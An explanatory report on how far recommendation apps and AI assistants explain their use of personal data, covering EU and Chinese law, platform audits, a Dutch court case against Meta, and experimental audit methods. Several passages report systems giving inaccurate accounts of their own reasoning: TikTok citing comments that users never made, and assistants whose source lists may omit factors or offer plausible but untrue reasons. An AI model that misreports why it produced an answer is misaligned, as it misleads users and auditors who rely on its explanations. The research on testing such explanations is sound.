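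Prighter's *Article 27 Recommender system transparency* reproduces the main rule. Platforms must set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them. They must explain why they suggest certain information, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If users can choose how results are ordered, platforms must let them switch at any time, directly from the part of the app that shows those results.

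Article 38 also requires the largest services to offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling, and Article 37 requires them to undergo the yearly audit at their own expense. A review site with 10 million European users must describe its main parameters, but it doesn't have to offer a list made without profiling or hire an auditor.

The law firm Freshfields notes that search engines don't have to publish their main parameters in their terms and conditions, but Article 38 does apply to the largest ones. A traveller looking for dinner therefore has slightly different rights in Google Maps and Google Search. AI assistants are harder to classify. Ask Maps is part of Google Maps, so the duties arguably cover it, but a standalone assistant that writes an answer for one person doesn't fit the definition of a platform well. Regulators might treat it as a search engine instead.

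### What "main parameters" can leave out

The DSA doesn't precisely define "main parameter", so companies have written their own definitions. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* collects the definitions that platforms gave their auditors. TikTok defined main parameters as "broad categories of signals", namely information about the user, the content and the interactions between them. Snap defined them as the "primary factors determining output". The audits of YouTube and X contain no definition. Under TikTok's definition, a map app could use the category "information about the user" to cover a hotel booking, a year of searches and a photo of a curry.

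Freshfields reads Article 27 as not requiring information on every parameter. The article also does not mention data suppliers. An app might list "ratings" as a main parameter without saying whether they come from its own users or from Yelp. It could then switch suppliers, and so change the order of the restaurants, without having to update its terms.

Platforms must explain "why certain information is suggested" in their terms and conditions, which are the same for every user. The traveller can learn from them that distance matters in general, but not whether distance or the hotel booking put the Thai restaurant second last night.

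The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to disclose the specific input data and weights that their systems use. This would tell users much more about the system, but not about how it produced a particular list of recommendations. According to the audit of X, the reasons for a parameter's importance "may not be static or continuous" because of the models involved. This is a fair objection to publishing one fixed set of weights, but platforms could still name the kinds of data they use and the companies that supply them.

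### Linking and unlinking Google services

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose very large services connect businesses with consumers. Article 5(2) generally prevents them from combining personal data from one of these core services with data from their other services unless the user agrees. Google's *EU Digital Markets Act (EU DMA) Compliance Report* (2025) describes how the company asks for this consent. Since March 2024, users in the EU have been able to decide separately whether to link Search, YouTube, Google's ad services, Google Play, Chrome, Google Shopping and Maps.

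A linked service can exchange personal data with all other linked services. If the traveller leaves Maps unlinked, Maps and the rest of Google can't use each other's data, with some exceptions. A booking email in Gmail therefore shouldn't influence the restaurants that Maps suggests. Leaving Maps unlinked is a stronger control than most of the settings described earlier because it covers every source outside Maps, including those the traveller doesn't know about.

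Users can't unlink most of Google's services from one another. Google lists dozens that are always linked for users in the European Economic Area outside Germany, including Workspace (which contains Gmail), Photos, Wallet, Flights, Accommodations, Waze and the Gemini apps. A traveller who unlinks Maps and then asks Gemini about dinner could still get suggestions shaped by a hotel booking in Gmail, if they had connected Gmail to Gemini.

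Even when a service is unlinked, Google may still share data to prevent fraud, block spam, comply with the law, or help someone complete a task "when two services are offered together". Showing a hotel reservation on a map might be an example of the last exception. That exception is the most relevant to recommendations, because it is unclear how closely two services must work together to qualify.

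Unlinking also disables some features. If Search and Maps aren't linked, for instance, the user can't save places in Search. Google describes an unlinked service as a "less personalized but equivalent alternative".

A user could ask for restaurants with Maps linked and again with Maps unlinked, but a changed list wouldn't show which service had mattered, and Maps history might reveal the hotel even without Gmail. The user could also compare results while signed out. Google treats signed-out visitors with a European IP address as having refused consent, so their results shouldn't draw on the cross-service data the rule covers. But signing out also removes the account's Maps history.

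The same rule applies to the hotel site Booking.com, which the Commission designated as a core service in May 2024. Booking Holdings' *2025 DMA Compliance Report* (2025) therefore has a section on traveller consent. Booking Holdings also owns OpenTable, so it generally needs a traveller's consent before it combines their hotel bookings with their restaurant reservations.

These reports contain the companies' own accounts of how they comply. Google says it has built systems that record each user's choice and enforce it throughout its infrastructure, but users can't verify this. Google's *Transparency Report* notes that the company also publishes an overview of how it profiles consumers across its core services, but a general overview can't confirm that Maps respected a particular user's choice at a given time.

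### China's rules on recommendation

China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation in internet services took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover personalised feeds, rankings and search filtering, so they apply to map and food delivery apps as well as social media. Providers must tell users prominently that they use such algorithms, and must publish their basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms.

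They must also offer an option that doesn't target the user's personal characteristics, or an easy way to turn algorithmic recommendations off. Article 38 of the DSA is similar but applies only to the largest services. The Chinese provisions go further on inferred data by requiring providers to let users select or delete the "user tags" behind personalised recommendations. If Amap stored its "office worker" hint as a tag, for example, a user should be able to remove it. The right is probably least useful where profiles are most compressed, because a habit stored only as part of a long list of numbers has no tag to delete.

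Another provision forbids unreasonable differences in price based on a consumer's preferences or buying habits, which matters for hotel apps. But an app can publish its system's "main mechanisms" without naming its data suppliers, and the European wording doesn't require it to name them either. Neither law requires the app to explain a particular list of restaurants.

### How the first auditors tested recommender systems

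*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first DSA audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The auditors followed a standard derived from financial auditing, under which they inspect documents, watch procedures, question managers, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat some checks themselves.

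These methods work well for an accounting control that stays the same until someone changes it. A recommender system learns continually from new data, so a test on one day may not show how it behaves a month later. KPMG acknowledged this problem, writing that it couldn't determine whether TikTok's options had altered recommendations appropriately "throughout the entire Evaluation Period" because it lacked evidence about all the changes TikTok had made. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that KPMG did find that the options changed how the systems performed. Both statements can be true if KPMG confirmed the effect when it checked but couldn't confirm it for the rest of the year.

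EY's work varied between companies. For YouTube it compared recommendations before and after a change of settings. For Facebook and Instagram it reported checking that the option was available and easy to reach, in two reports that Solarova and colleagues found nearly identical. The institute's comparison shows how widely the auditors' approaches to Article 38 differed:

| Platform | How the auditor checked the option without profiling |
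|---|---|
| YouTube | Inspected the code and compared results before and after turning off settings based on profiling |
| Pinterest | Inspected the code and the model's documentation |
| Snap | Confirmed from the code and documentation that the user's choice reached the recommender system |
| TikTok | Assessed the option's design and implementation, and found that it uses location |
| Facebook | Questioned managers and checked that an option existed |
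| X | Reduced its planned tests because the necessary experts weren't available |

Only the YouTube test comes close to measuring influence, because it compared results with and without profiling. Snap's auditor established that the choice entered the system, which is weaker evidence because an input can enter a system without changing what it recommends. The Knight-Georgetown Institute considers YouTube's audit the most robust of the group. Solarova and colleagues are more critical, noting that EY didn't measure how much the options changed the results, and that an option may remove some data while the system still targets people by their behaviour in other ways.

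Google may use recent searches to recommend places even when personalised recommendations are off. An auditor who checked only that the setting existed would miss this.

The results also gave auditors little reason to be candid. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube received positive ones for claims without supporting statistics. A positive opinion from one firm therefore isn't directly comparable with a negative one from another. The researchers read only the public versions of four reports, so they may have missed better tests described in confidential annexes. They also couldn't verify that the auditors had done what they reported.

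Fabbri and Ludovico Boratto similarly conclude from the audit and risk reports of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube that the platforms offer no substantive interpretation of the law's requirements and tend towards minimal compliance. Their analysis was first published in 2025 and appears as a chapter in Fabbri's *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (2026). Fabbri also reports that the page on which Facebook was supposed to list the main parameters for its notifications appeared blank until an update in March 2025.

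The auditors can reasonably answer that the law is vague. EY wrote in its Facebook audit that many obligations needed the company's own legal interpretation or benchmark. The company therefore defines part of the standard that its paid auditor applies. For example, the law requires the choice of recommender to be "directly and easily accessible". Pinterest took this to mean a pop-up on the home page and one click, while Snap defined "easily accessible" as "available to all users". A setting four menus deep would meet Snap's definition, though Snap separately required the option to be visible. Common definitions would make the audits easier to compare, but as Solarova and colleagues acknowledge, a rigid standard could suit some platforms badly and soon become outdated.

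### What EY found at Google Maps

EY's second audit of Google Maps, covering June 2024 to May 2025, reached a "positive with comments" result on the duty to publish main parameters. EY found that Maps had provided the complete list in its terms and conditions, but asked for one change to the description of the community feed, which shows updates from other Maps users and suggests places. Google had written that the feed included "recommendations based on your preferences and past activities", and EY wanted it to name "recency" as a parameter.

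Google agreed to review the text and make recency explicit, and EY recommended that it do so by the end of 2025. In March 2026, Google's public description still contained the general phrase, followed by a mention of "places that you searched for recently". The mention of recent searches may be the company's response, although the description doesn't use the word "recency".

EY's comment shows how little detail can satisfy Article 27. EY accepted the list as complete even though Google doesn't define prominence or name its data suppliers. The only change EY requested was to one word about a secondary feature.

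Google's report lists the findings that still needed action after the audit. None of those for Maps concerns Article 38, so EY probably gave a positive opinion on the option without profiling, although the list omits problems that Google had fixed by the end of the audit. A positive opinion also allows for some failures, because EY required a control to work for at least 95% of the period and allowed errors of up to 5%.

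Despite these results, EY's overall opinion on Maps was negative. The Commission's rules require a negative overall opinion if a service fails even one obligation, and Maps had failed to publish some of its terms in all 24 official EU languages. In two of 30 sampled cases, Google's services had also failed to tell people who reported illegal content how to challenge a decision. Google objects that this rule gives an inaccurate picture, since its five audited services complied with 331 of 352 obligations, or 94%. The objection is reasonable, because a reader who saw only the word "negative" might conclude that Maps had hidden something about its recommendations, when the failures were unrelated to them.

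KPMG compared the audit reports and found that platforms had continuing trouble with their terms and conditions, their handling of reports about illegal content, and their transparency reports. Recommender systems weren't among these recurring problems. The Maps audit suggests this is because the duty to explain them is easy to meet, although platforms may also be explaining them well.

The audit period ended in May 2025, more than a year before Ask Maps could connect to Gmail, so EY's opinion can't cover that feature. Yearly audits will often lag behind new data sources. Booking.com has also been audited, and its notice, *Digital Services Act*, links to a report for August 2023 to May 2024 and to a separate document on the measures the company planned in response.

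### Bits of Freedom v Meta

A Dutch court examined recommendation settings more closely than the auditors had. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights organisation, sued Meta over the feeds on Facebook and Instagram that don't use profiling. It complained that the option was hard to find, and that the apps returned to a profiled feed when users closed them or moved to another section. People who chose a chronological home page also lost access to essential functions.

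On 2 October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that Meta had breached Articles 27 and 38, as Fabbri recounts. Article 27 gives users the right to select and modify their preferred option "at any time", but doesn't say the choice must last. The judges reasoned that someone who has actively chosen a feed without profiling doesn't reverse that decision by opening another part of the app. Making people choose repeatedly would cause "choice fatigue" and undermine their autonomy. The court ordered Meta to keep the choice in place and make it easier to find, and pointed to the simple "For you" and "Latest" buttons in Meta's own comments sections as a model.

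Meta argued that the Commission and European regulators should decide such questions, rather than courts in individual countries. This argument has some practical merit, because different national rulings could force a company to build a different interface for each country. Fabbri considers it legally unsound, since private parties can also enforce the DSA in court. Meta also said that it needed at least six to twelve months to make the changes, but that any order should end after the Dutch election on 29 October. Fabbri notes that under these terms the order would have expired before Meta changed anything.

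Meta introduced the new interface on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling and six days after an extended deadline. Technical problems delayed it until mid-March for around 4% of users. Meta appealed, but the day before the hearing it withdrew all but its procedural objections, which mainly concerned whether the case had been urgent. On 10 March the appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Because Meta had dropped its other objections, the court did not fully review the lower court's reading of Article 27.

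The order protects only users in the Netherlands, though other courts may follow its reasoning. It also casts doubt on the earlier audits, because EY had found Facebook's option directly and easily accessible, while the court found that the home page and the short-video section failed that requirement. Meta may have changed the interface after the audit period ended in 2024, but the findings could equally differ because EY used Meta's own definition of "directly and easily accessible".

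Whether the opt-out persists also matters to anyone trying to measure the influence of personal data. A traveller might turn off personalisation, check a list of restaurants, close the app and check again the next day. If the app has turned personalisation back on without telling them, they may think they are comparing two non-personalised lists when the second used their history.

### Gaps in X's published code

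X, formerly Twitter, voluntarily published much of its recommender system's code in 2023 and updated the release in 2025. The company said the code would let outsiders determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how much an auditor could learn from it.

The release has about 615,000 lines of code. Instead of reading it from beginning to end, Bekavac and Mayer started with the finished list of posts a user sees and traced each decision back to the data and software behind it. They also checked that X's current system could reach each piece of code, because the release still contained parts of older versions. These included 36 references to missing settings that would otherwise have looked like gaps in the live system.

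Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the live system depended on something X hadn't published. They graded components by how much an outsider could inspect:

| What an outsider can see | Example | Number of the 13 gaps |
|---|---|---|
| The rule and its values | A rule that removes posts older than 48 hours | 0 |
| The rule, but not the values X uses | The 30 weights that combine predictions into a score | 3 |
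| Only a request to outside software | The main ranking model | 6 |
| Only a name | The table of "evergreen" content | 4 |

Partial code can explain little about a ranking system when it omits the real weights. X's system predicts how likely a user is to like, repost or reply to a post, multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results. In the published code, all 30 weights are set to zero, and X supplies the real values when the system runs. An auditor can therefore see which reactions X predicts but not how much each one counts in the ranking.

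Other values have defaults that allow an example. For a reply from an account that the viewer doesn't follow, the code multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by another 0.75 because the post is a reply:

0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625

The post would keep about 56% of its score. But X can replace both numbers in the live system, so this calculation might not apply to any real post.

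Researchers can still use published code to answer some questions that a policy leaves open. X's language model, Grok, can label posts by political inclination, and a comment in the code states that the label doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score or model input in the released code that used the label. This is better evidence than the comment alone, though unpublished services could still read the label. Bekavac and Mayer also found that the code can log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each user sees, although this logging is off by default.

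Bekavac and Mayer accept that trade secrets and the risk of manipulation explain some omissions, but note that outsiders can't judge whether a given omission was necessary. They suggest that X could publish the live values of its settings, mark code that no longer runs, and document the instructions it gives to Grok.

Under Article 40 of the DSA, approved researchers can request unpublished data, possibly including source code, to study "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or public health. One traveller's restaurant recommendations are unlikely to count as such a risk. If Google published the code for Maps, as X has done with its own, an engineer might find the line that passes a hotel booking to the ranking model. But the engineer still couldn't calculate whether the booking had moved the Thai restaurant up the list without the live settings, the model itself and the traveller's data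 from that evening.

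## Explanations shown with a result and experiments that test them

Some AI assistants now show users which of their own data went into a particular answer. Google introduced such references for Gemini and AI Mode in January 2026, and OpenAI added a list of personal sources to ChatGPT's answers in May. These tools come closer than any privacy policy, data download or audit to explaining why a user got a particular result, because they concern one answer to one person. But the company's explanation may be incomplete or wrong, and users can't tell this from the explanation alone. Researchers can test it without the company's code by changing one piece of data and seeing whether the results change.

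### What ChatGPT lists under an answer

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that when ChatGPT uses personal information, a list called Sources may appear below the answer. The list can include a past chat, a saved memory, a custom instruction (a standing request from the user), a file or an email from a connected account. If ChatGPT turns a request for nearby restaurants into a search for vegan ones, the user might now see the memory "is vegan" under the answer, without having to inspect the browser's traffic.

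OpenAI warns that the list "may not show every factor that shaped a response". VentureBeat reports that OpenAI has promised to make the list more complete over time. OpenAI's examples are all things the user wrote, saved or received, and don't include the location that ChatGPT estimates from an IP address or the company that supplied the restaurants. ChatGPT also offers a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI says this can omit details from sources that it doesn't display individually. A user who finds nothing about vegan food in either place can't be sure that ChatGPT didn't use that information.

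Users can correct or delete a saved memory from the list, delete a chat, open a file or email, and mark a source as relevant or not. Removing a fact completely takes more work because ChatGPT may hold several copies. If a user deletes the chat in which they mentioned being vegan, a saved memory of it may remain. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to the fact less often but doesn't delete the original. When a user shares a conversation through a link, OpenAI leaves out the personal sources. This protects the user's privacy, but a friend who receives the restaurant list can't see that it was tailored to someone else.

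VentureBeat pointed out that ChatGPT's list may disagree with the logs that businesses often keep of the data their own AI systems retrieve. Ordinary users have no second log to compare with the list. Malcolm Harkins of the security company HiddenLayer told the magazine that the feature was "directionally useful but insufficient on its own".

### What Gemini and AI Mode show

Google's promise for Gemini is looser. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) says that the assistant "will try to reference or explain" the information it used from connected apps, and that users can ask for more if it doesn't. Woodward, a Google vice president, asked Gemini about tyres for the family minivan. It suggested one set for daily driving and another for all weather conditions, and referred to family road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in Google Photos. Woodward could confirm the trips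 by opening the photos, but couldn't tell whether Gemini would have suggested the same tyres without the photos. Asking Gemini for more wouldn't settle this, because a language model can give a plausible reason that isn't the real one.

In AI Mode, the references are small icons for Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search beside the text that draws on each app. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the search consultant Glenn Gabe documented them on 28 January 2026 and found that users could tap an icon and click through to the underlying information or photos. PPC Land contradicts itself on how specific the references are. It first says that tapping an icon reveals the content used, but later says that a future version might identify individual emails. Gabe's first-hand description supports the first claim, at least for photos. If users saw only a Gmail icon, they would know that Google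 had used their inbox, but not whether it had used a hotel booking or a restaurant's newsletter.

Gabe documented the icons six months before Ask Maps could connect to Gmail, so his examples can't show whether Ask Maps has them too.

Gemini users can correct a mistake by replying to it, or regenerate an answer without personalisation. Woodward gives the example of someone with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini might infer that this person loves golf, when they go there because they love their son. Citing the photos would accurately show which data Gemini used, but the inference would still be wrong. Similarly, a traveller who photographed curries for a relative's restaurant could get Thai recommendations. To notice the mistake, the traveller would need to see both the photos and what Gemini inferred from them.

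A correction may also wear off. In *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used test accounts to try to stop TikTok from showing videos on a topic. Marking videos as "Not interested" worked best, but once the accounts stopped giving such signals, the topic came to dominate many of their feeds again. TikTok's feed responds continually to behaviour, so an explicit note in an assistant's memory may last longer. But if Gemini inferred a taste from photos that are still in the user's library, it could plausibly infer the same taste again.

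### Why a list of sources doesn't measure influence

Only the removal test described earlier would show whether a listed item, or an unlisted one, affected the answer. There are four possibilities:

| | Removing the item changes the answer | Removing the item changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant lists the item** | The list identifies a real influence | The assistant read the item, but it made no difference |
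| **The assistant doesn't list the item** | The list omits a real influence | The omission is correct |

Suppose the assistant retrieves the hotel booking and a note that the traveller likes Thai food, then recommends the Thai restaurant next door. If the traveller's question already named the street, and the restaurant has the best ratings there, the assistant might have chosen it anyway. In that case, both items would appear in the list although neither had any influence. The user can't tell from the list whether the note determined the recommendation or had no effect.

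Dismissing a listed item because it looks irrelevant would be equally risky, since it may still have shaped the result. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can identify when a stored preference should be disregarded. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep, and the assistant recommends fast tracks. The researchers paired preferences with requests and asked four models whether each preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. When the preference should have been ignored, people chose correctly 86% of the time. The models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, with GPT-5 at 12%, even though their instructions told them to judge whether each preference applied.

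The models made similar mistakes when they wrote full answers. They seldom neglected a relevant preference, but they often limited their suggestions to fit an irrelevant one. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Three of the four models fit this pattern, but the smallest model had the lowest score. The assistants in use in late 2026 run on newer models that may do better. Even so, a traveller who sees an old note about spicy food listed under a request for a quiet breakfast shouldn't assume that the note had no effect.

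### TikTok's false explanations

Researchers have found serious errors in the explanations of at least one large recommender system. According to Dazed, TikTok began rolling out a question mark icon in its video feed on 20 December 2022. Users could tap it to see why TikTok had recommended a video, with reasons such as their previous interactions.

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used automated test accounts to collect TikTok's explanations for recommended videos, then compared them with information about the videos and each account's activity. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never posted a comment. Some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, appeared in every explanation.

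The researchers could prove that the comment explanation was false without knowing anything about TikTok's ranking model, because they had a complete record of each account's behaviour and the accounts that received the explanation had posted no comments. A real user who has posted hundreds of comments might believe the same explanation.

This kind of check catches only explanations that contradict the account's record. If an account had commented on a similar video, an explanation citing that comment would have passed, even if the comment had played no part in the recommendation. The true share of misleading explanations could therefore be higher than the share the check finds. Solarova and colleagues cite the study as a warning to auditors, who may be relying on information that a platform itself generated to judge its compliance.

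ChatGPT and AI Mode are less likely to make this mistake if their references open real chats, emails or photos. Omissions are harder for users to detect because nothing on the screen contradicts what they know, so finding one requires an experiment.

### How matched accounts reveal the use of data

Suppose researchers want to know whether a hotel booking in Gmail changes which restaurants are recommended to a user. They create pairs of accounts with the same age, language, settings and search history, and connect them from the same place. In a treated pair, one account receives the booking and the other receives an email of similar length about something else. In a control pair, both accounts receive the unrelated email. The researchers then request dinner suggestions through all the accounts at the same moment.

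Two identical accounts can get different lists, so the control pairs measure how much variation to expect when no personal data has changed. The app may update its data between the two requests, send the requests to servers with slightly different copies of that data, or include one account in a test of a new design. An assistant may also word its search differently each time.

In an invented result, each list contains 20 restaurants. The control pairs differ in 2 of the 20 on average, or 10%, and the treated pairs differ in 5, or 25%. The estimated effect of the booking is therefore

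25% − 10% = 15 percentage points

or about three restaurants per list. A researcher without control pairs would have attributed all five to the booking.

Subtraction gives only an approximate answer, because the booking and chance may both affect the same place in the list, and it can differ only once. If the two act independently, the share p of places that the booking changes satisfies

1 − (1 − 0.10)(1 − p) = 0.25

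which gives p ≈ 0.17. At this level of noise, the correction from 15% to 17% is small. If control pairs differed in half their results, it would be much larger, and the researchers would need many more runs to see any effect at all.

Repeated runs also show whether chance could explain the result. If researchers test five treated pairs and five control pairs, and the booking has no effect, every treated pair would differ more than every control pair in only one of 252 experiments on average. With two treated and two control pairs, this would happen in one of six, so the result would be weak evidence. The traveller who changes a setting and compares two lists has only one treated pair and no control pair to compare it with.

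The average also doesn't show which restaurants moved. To answer the traveller's question about the Thai restaurant, the researchers would have to record its position in every run and compare its positions for accounts with and without the booking.

### Early tests on search engines

Studies of Google Search developed much of this method. For *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, researchers recruited people with Google accounts through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and had them run the same searches. After controlling for noise, they attributed differences in 11.7% of the results to personalisation. Real accounts like these are better than artificial ones for measuring how much personalisation people experience. To find the causes, the researchers then created artificial accounts, which let them change a single input.

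*Location, Location, Location* (Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues, 2015) focuses on how a user's location affects Google's results. Location is convenient to test because researchers can vary it without first building up months of behaviour. It is also worth controlling for in any test of restaurant recommendations, because otherwise a booking could seem influential merely because the accounts were in different neighbourhoods.

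More recent work on TikTok shows how measuring noise can change a conclusion. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* compared the comments shown to 17 accounts trained to show left-leaning or right-leaning preferences and to five new accounts, under 65 politically neutral videos about the 2024 US election. The top comments were largely the same for all accounts, but for some videos their order differed significantly more between the political groups than within each group. Accounts with the same politics also saw comments in different orders, so the differences within each group measured noise, as the control pairs did.

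### XRay and Sunlight

Testing one email at a time becomes impractical when an inbox contains dozens. *XRay* (2014), by Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues at Columbia University, describes a tool that tests many emails at once. The tool creates "shadow accounts", each containing a different selection of the user's emails, and looks for ads that appear only in accounts containing a particular email.

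For example, one shadow account might contain a hotel booking and a curry recipe, a second the booking and a flight confirmation, and a third the recipe and the flight confirmation. If a restaurant ad appears in the first two accounts but not the third, the booking is the likely cause. The tool calculates the probability that each email triggered the ad, because ads don't always appear in every account that contains the triggering email.

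The number of accounts XRay needed grew slowly, from 8 for two emails to 21 for 51, although in principle it could need one for every combination of emails. The researchers first bought four Gmail ads aimed at unusual topics such as falconry and steampunk, and XRay matched all four to the right emails. In a larger test with 20 emails, they judged that 121 of the 193 ads were targeted, and XRay found 109 of these, or 90%.

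They also searched for ads aimed at sensitive topics. An ad for "shamanic healing" over the phone appeared only in accounts containing an email about depression. The ad did not mention depression, so a person who clicked on it could have revealed something about their health to the advertiser without realising it.

XRay did equally well on Amazon's product recommendations and YouTube's video recommendations, identifying over 90% of the connections between inputs and results. But the researchers checked its answers against the companies' own explanations, such as Amazon's "Why recommended?" link. The test therefore shows that XRay's answers usually matched those explanations, but not that XRay or the companies were right, which matters given the later findings about TikTok. Gmail offered no such explanations, so project members mostly decided by hand which ads were targeted.

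XRay performed worse when data overlapped. When the researchers put several copies of some emails in an inbox, the tool found only 48% of the targeted ads, even with 35 shadow accounts. An account without one copy usually still had another, so the ad appeared anyway. Grouping emails that attracted the same ads and varying each group as a whole raised the figure to nearly 70% with 16 accounts. The booking and the location history in the earlier example would cause the same problem.

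XRay gave no level of confidence for individual findings, a gap the same team addressed with its next tool, Sunlight. *Sunlight* (2015), by Lecuyer, Spahn and colleagues, reviewed 12 earlier studies and tools and found that most either couldn't test many inputs or didn't properly measure how reliable their results were.

Sunlight places inputs in accounts at random and divides the resulting data into two parts. It uses the first part to form hypotheses that people can read, such as "this ad targets the email about skiing", and tests them on the second. It requires stronger evidence when it tests more hypotheses.

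The last step matters because large experiments produce many coincidences. Suppose each email is in 20% of the accounts, and an ad appears in three of the accounts set aside for testing. The chance that all three contain a particular email by luck is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8%. That looks convincing for one email and one ad. But a researcher who checks 1,000 unrelated combinations should expect about eight such matches by chance. In Sunlight's largest test of ads on websites, 75% of the hypotheses passed the usual 5% threshold before correction. Only 21% passed after the strictest correction. Some of the discarded hypotheses may have been true, since an ad that appears in only a few accounts can't provide enough evidence. A study of restaurant recommendations would face the same limit with a restaurant that the app seldom suggests.

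With this stricter method, the researchers found evidence that contradicted two statements in which Google denied that ads targeted certain sensitive or prohibited topics. Even when they found strong evidence of a connection, they couldn't always explain it. An ad for a luggage company appeared 437 times over three days, almost always beside an email about ordering cheap drugs online. The researchers thought the ad was probably targeted but couldn't see why.

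The Gmail advertising system they studied was already obsolete when they published, so these results are not evidence of how Google uses Gmail today. Researchers could still use the method to study restaurant recommendations, by giving accounts random combinations of hotel bookings, food photos and saved preferences, then checking which of these affected the results. They would have to measure where each restaurant ranks as well as whether it appears, because a popular restaurant may appear in every list.

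### How quickly the findings expire

Researchers would also need to repeat such an experiment regularly. *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok* describes how researchers at KInIT, a Slovak institute, tried to reproduce earlier studies that had used automated accounts. TikTok changed so often during the seven-month project that they had to keep updating their software. For example, a program that accepts cookies by looking for a button labelled "Allow All" stops working when TikTok changes the label to "Accept". The researchers also attributed some of the difficulty to the earlier studies' methods, and found that many results held only for a short time.

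Solarova and colleagues, who work at the same institute and want regulators to use more of these experiments, acknowledge another weakness. Researchers usually script a test account's behaviour by hand, so it is unrealistic and covers only a small part of what people do. A test account that searches only for noodle bars might get much more personalised results than a user with varied tastes.

### Comparing answers with and without a memory

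AI assistants are in one respect easier to test than feeds, because a researcher can ask a language model the same question with and without a stored memory. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) used this comparison to decide which memories an assistant should keep.

In the motivating example, a user plans a farewell dinner for a vegetarian colleague, and the assistant wrongly records that the user is vegetarian. When the user asks for a steakhouse for their own birthday three weeks later, the assistant removes the beef dishes and warns them about their diet.

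ConMem is designed to catch such errors before the assistant saves the memory. It generates three future requests: one for which the memory should be useful, one for which it should make no difference, and one in which a change of person, time or purpose might make it harmful. A language model answers each request once with the memory and once without it. A language model then compares the answers without being told which one used the memory. A separate language model, the "attribution auditor", is given all the information and judges whether the memory caused the difference.

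ConMem then gives each request a score and averages the three. For the mistaken vegetarian memory, the calculation might go as follows:

| Invented request | Effect of the memory | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest somewhere for my dinner tonight | Wrongly limits the list to vegetarian restaurants | −1.0 |
| Help me format a spreadsheet | None | 0 |
| Find a steakhouse for my birthday | Removes suitable restaurants | −1.5 |

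The average is −2.5 / 3, or about −0.83. Because it is negative, ConMem would reject the memory.

Zhang and colleagues tested ConMem on 1,079 memories that people had marked as suitable or unsuitable for storage. It made the right decision for 75.16% of them. That is only slightly better than storing everything, which would have been right for 72.2% because people wanted to keep most of the memories. ConMem rejected 39.33% of the 300 memories people didn't want stored. It rejected only a third of the memories that attributed a fact to the wrong person, as in the vegetarian example, but that figure is imprecise because the test included just 15 such cases.

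The accuracy of ConMem's decisions dropped sharply, to 55.05%, when the researchers removed the attribution auditor and treated every preference between the two answers as an effect of the memory. This supports separating the effect of an input from other variation. But ConMem relies on a language model's judgment to do this, whereas matched-account studies measure the variation with control pairs. ConMem generates only one answer with the memory and one without it per request, so it can't show how much two answers without the memory would have differed.

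The researchers also left the user's earlier conversations out of both answers to isolate the effect of the memory. In a live assistant, the conversation about the vegetarian colleague might still be available and lead to the same mistake after the memory was gone. The researchers used synthetic conversations and ran the models themselves, so their results don't show how often ChatGPT or Gemini makes such errors. This kind of test is practical, since it took 14 calls to a language model per memory, plus one more when the score was zero.

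### Testing the assistants' own lists

A similar comparison could test whether ChatGPT's sources or Gemini's references identify the data that affected the response. OpenAI and VentureBeat mention no independent test of ChatGPT's sources, and Woodward and PPC Land mention no such test of Gemini's references.

Researchers could save known facts in test accounts, ask for restaurant recommendations, and repeat each request with one fact removed. They would count how often the assistant listed a fact that made no difference, and how often it omitted one that did. The second count would be more useful, because OpenAI admits that its list may be incomplete but doesn't say how often. Control runs would again be necessary, since an assistant's recommendations can change for reasons unrelated to the user's data.

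Users can try a rough version of this kind of experiment themselves. ChatGPT offers temporary chats without personalisation, and Gemini can regenerate an answer without it. A user could ask for restaurants five times with personalisation and five times without. If the Thai restaurant appeared in all five personalised lists and none of the others, personal data would be a likely reason. Like the "Try without" link in Google Search, this test can't separate the effect of the booking from that of the food preference. Deleting only the food preference would test its effect more directly, but OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to work, and a copy may remain in an old chat.

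### What test accounts can't reproduce

Even with a realistic hotel booking added, an account created last week lacks ten years of searches, photos and journeys. If an app gives a single booking less weight when it has more data about a person, a test on new accounts will exaggerate the booking's influence on most travellers. The test could also miss effects that appear only after years of use, such as a habit still reflected in a user embedding after the original records are gone.

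Donated data can help with this problem. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) analysed histories from real TikTok users as well as data from automated accounts, and modelled how the recommended videos related to each user's earlier behaviour. The researchers suggest that their model could generate detailed explanations for users, but acknowledge that their volunteers may not represent TikTok's users. Researchers also can't rerun a real history, so a volunteer's record might show that an app recommended more Thai restaurants after they photographed a curry, but not what it would have recommended without the photo.

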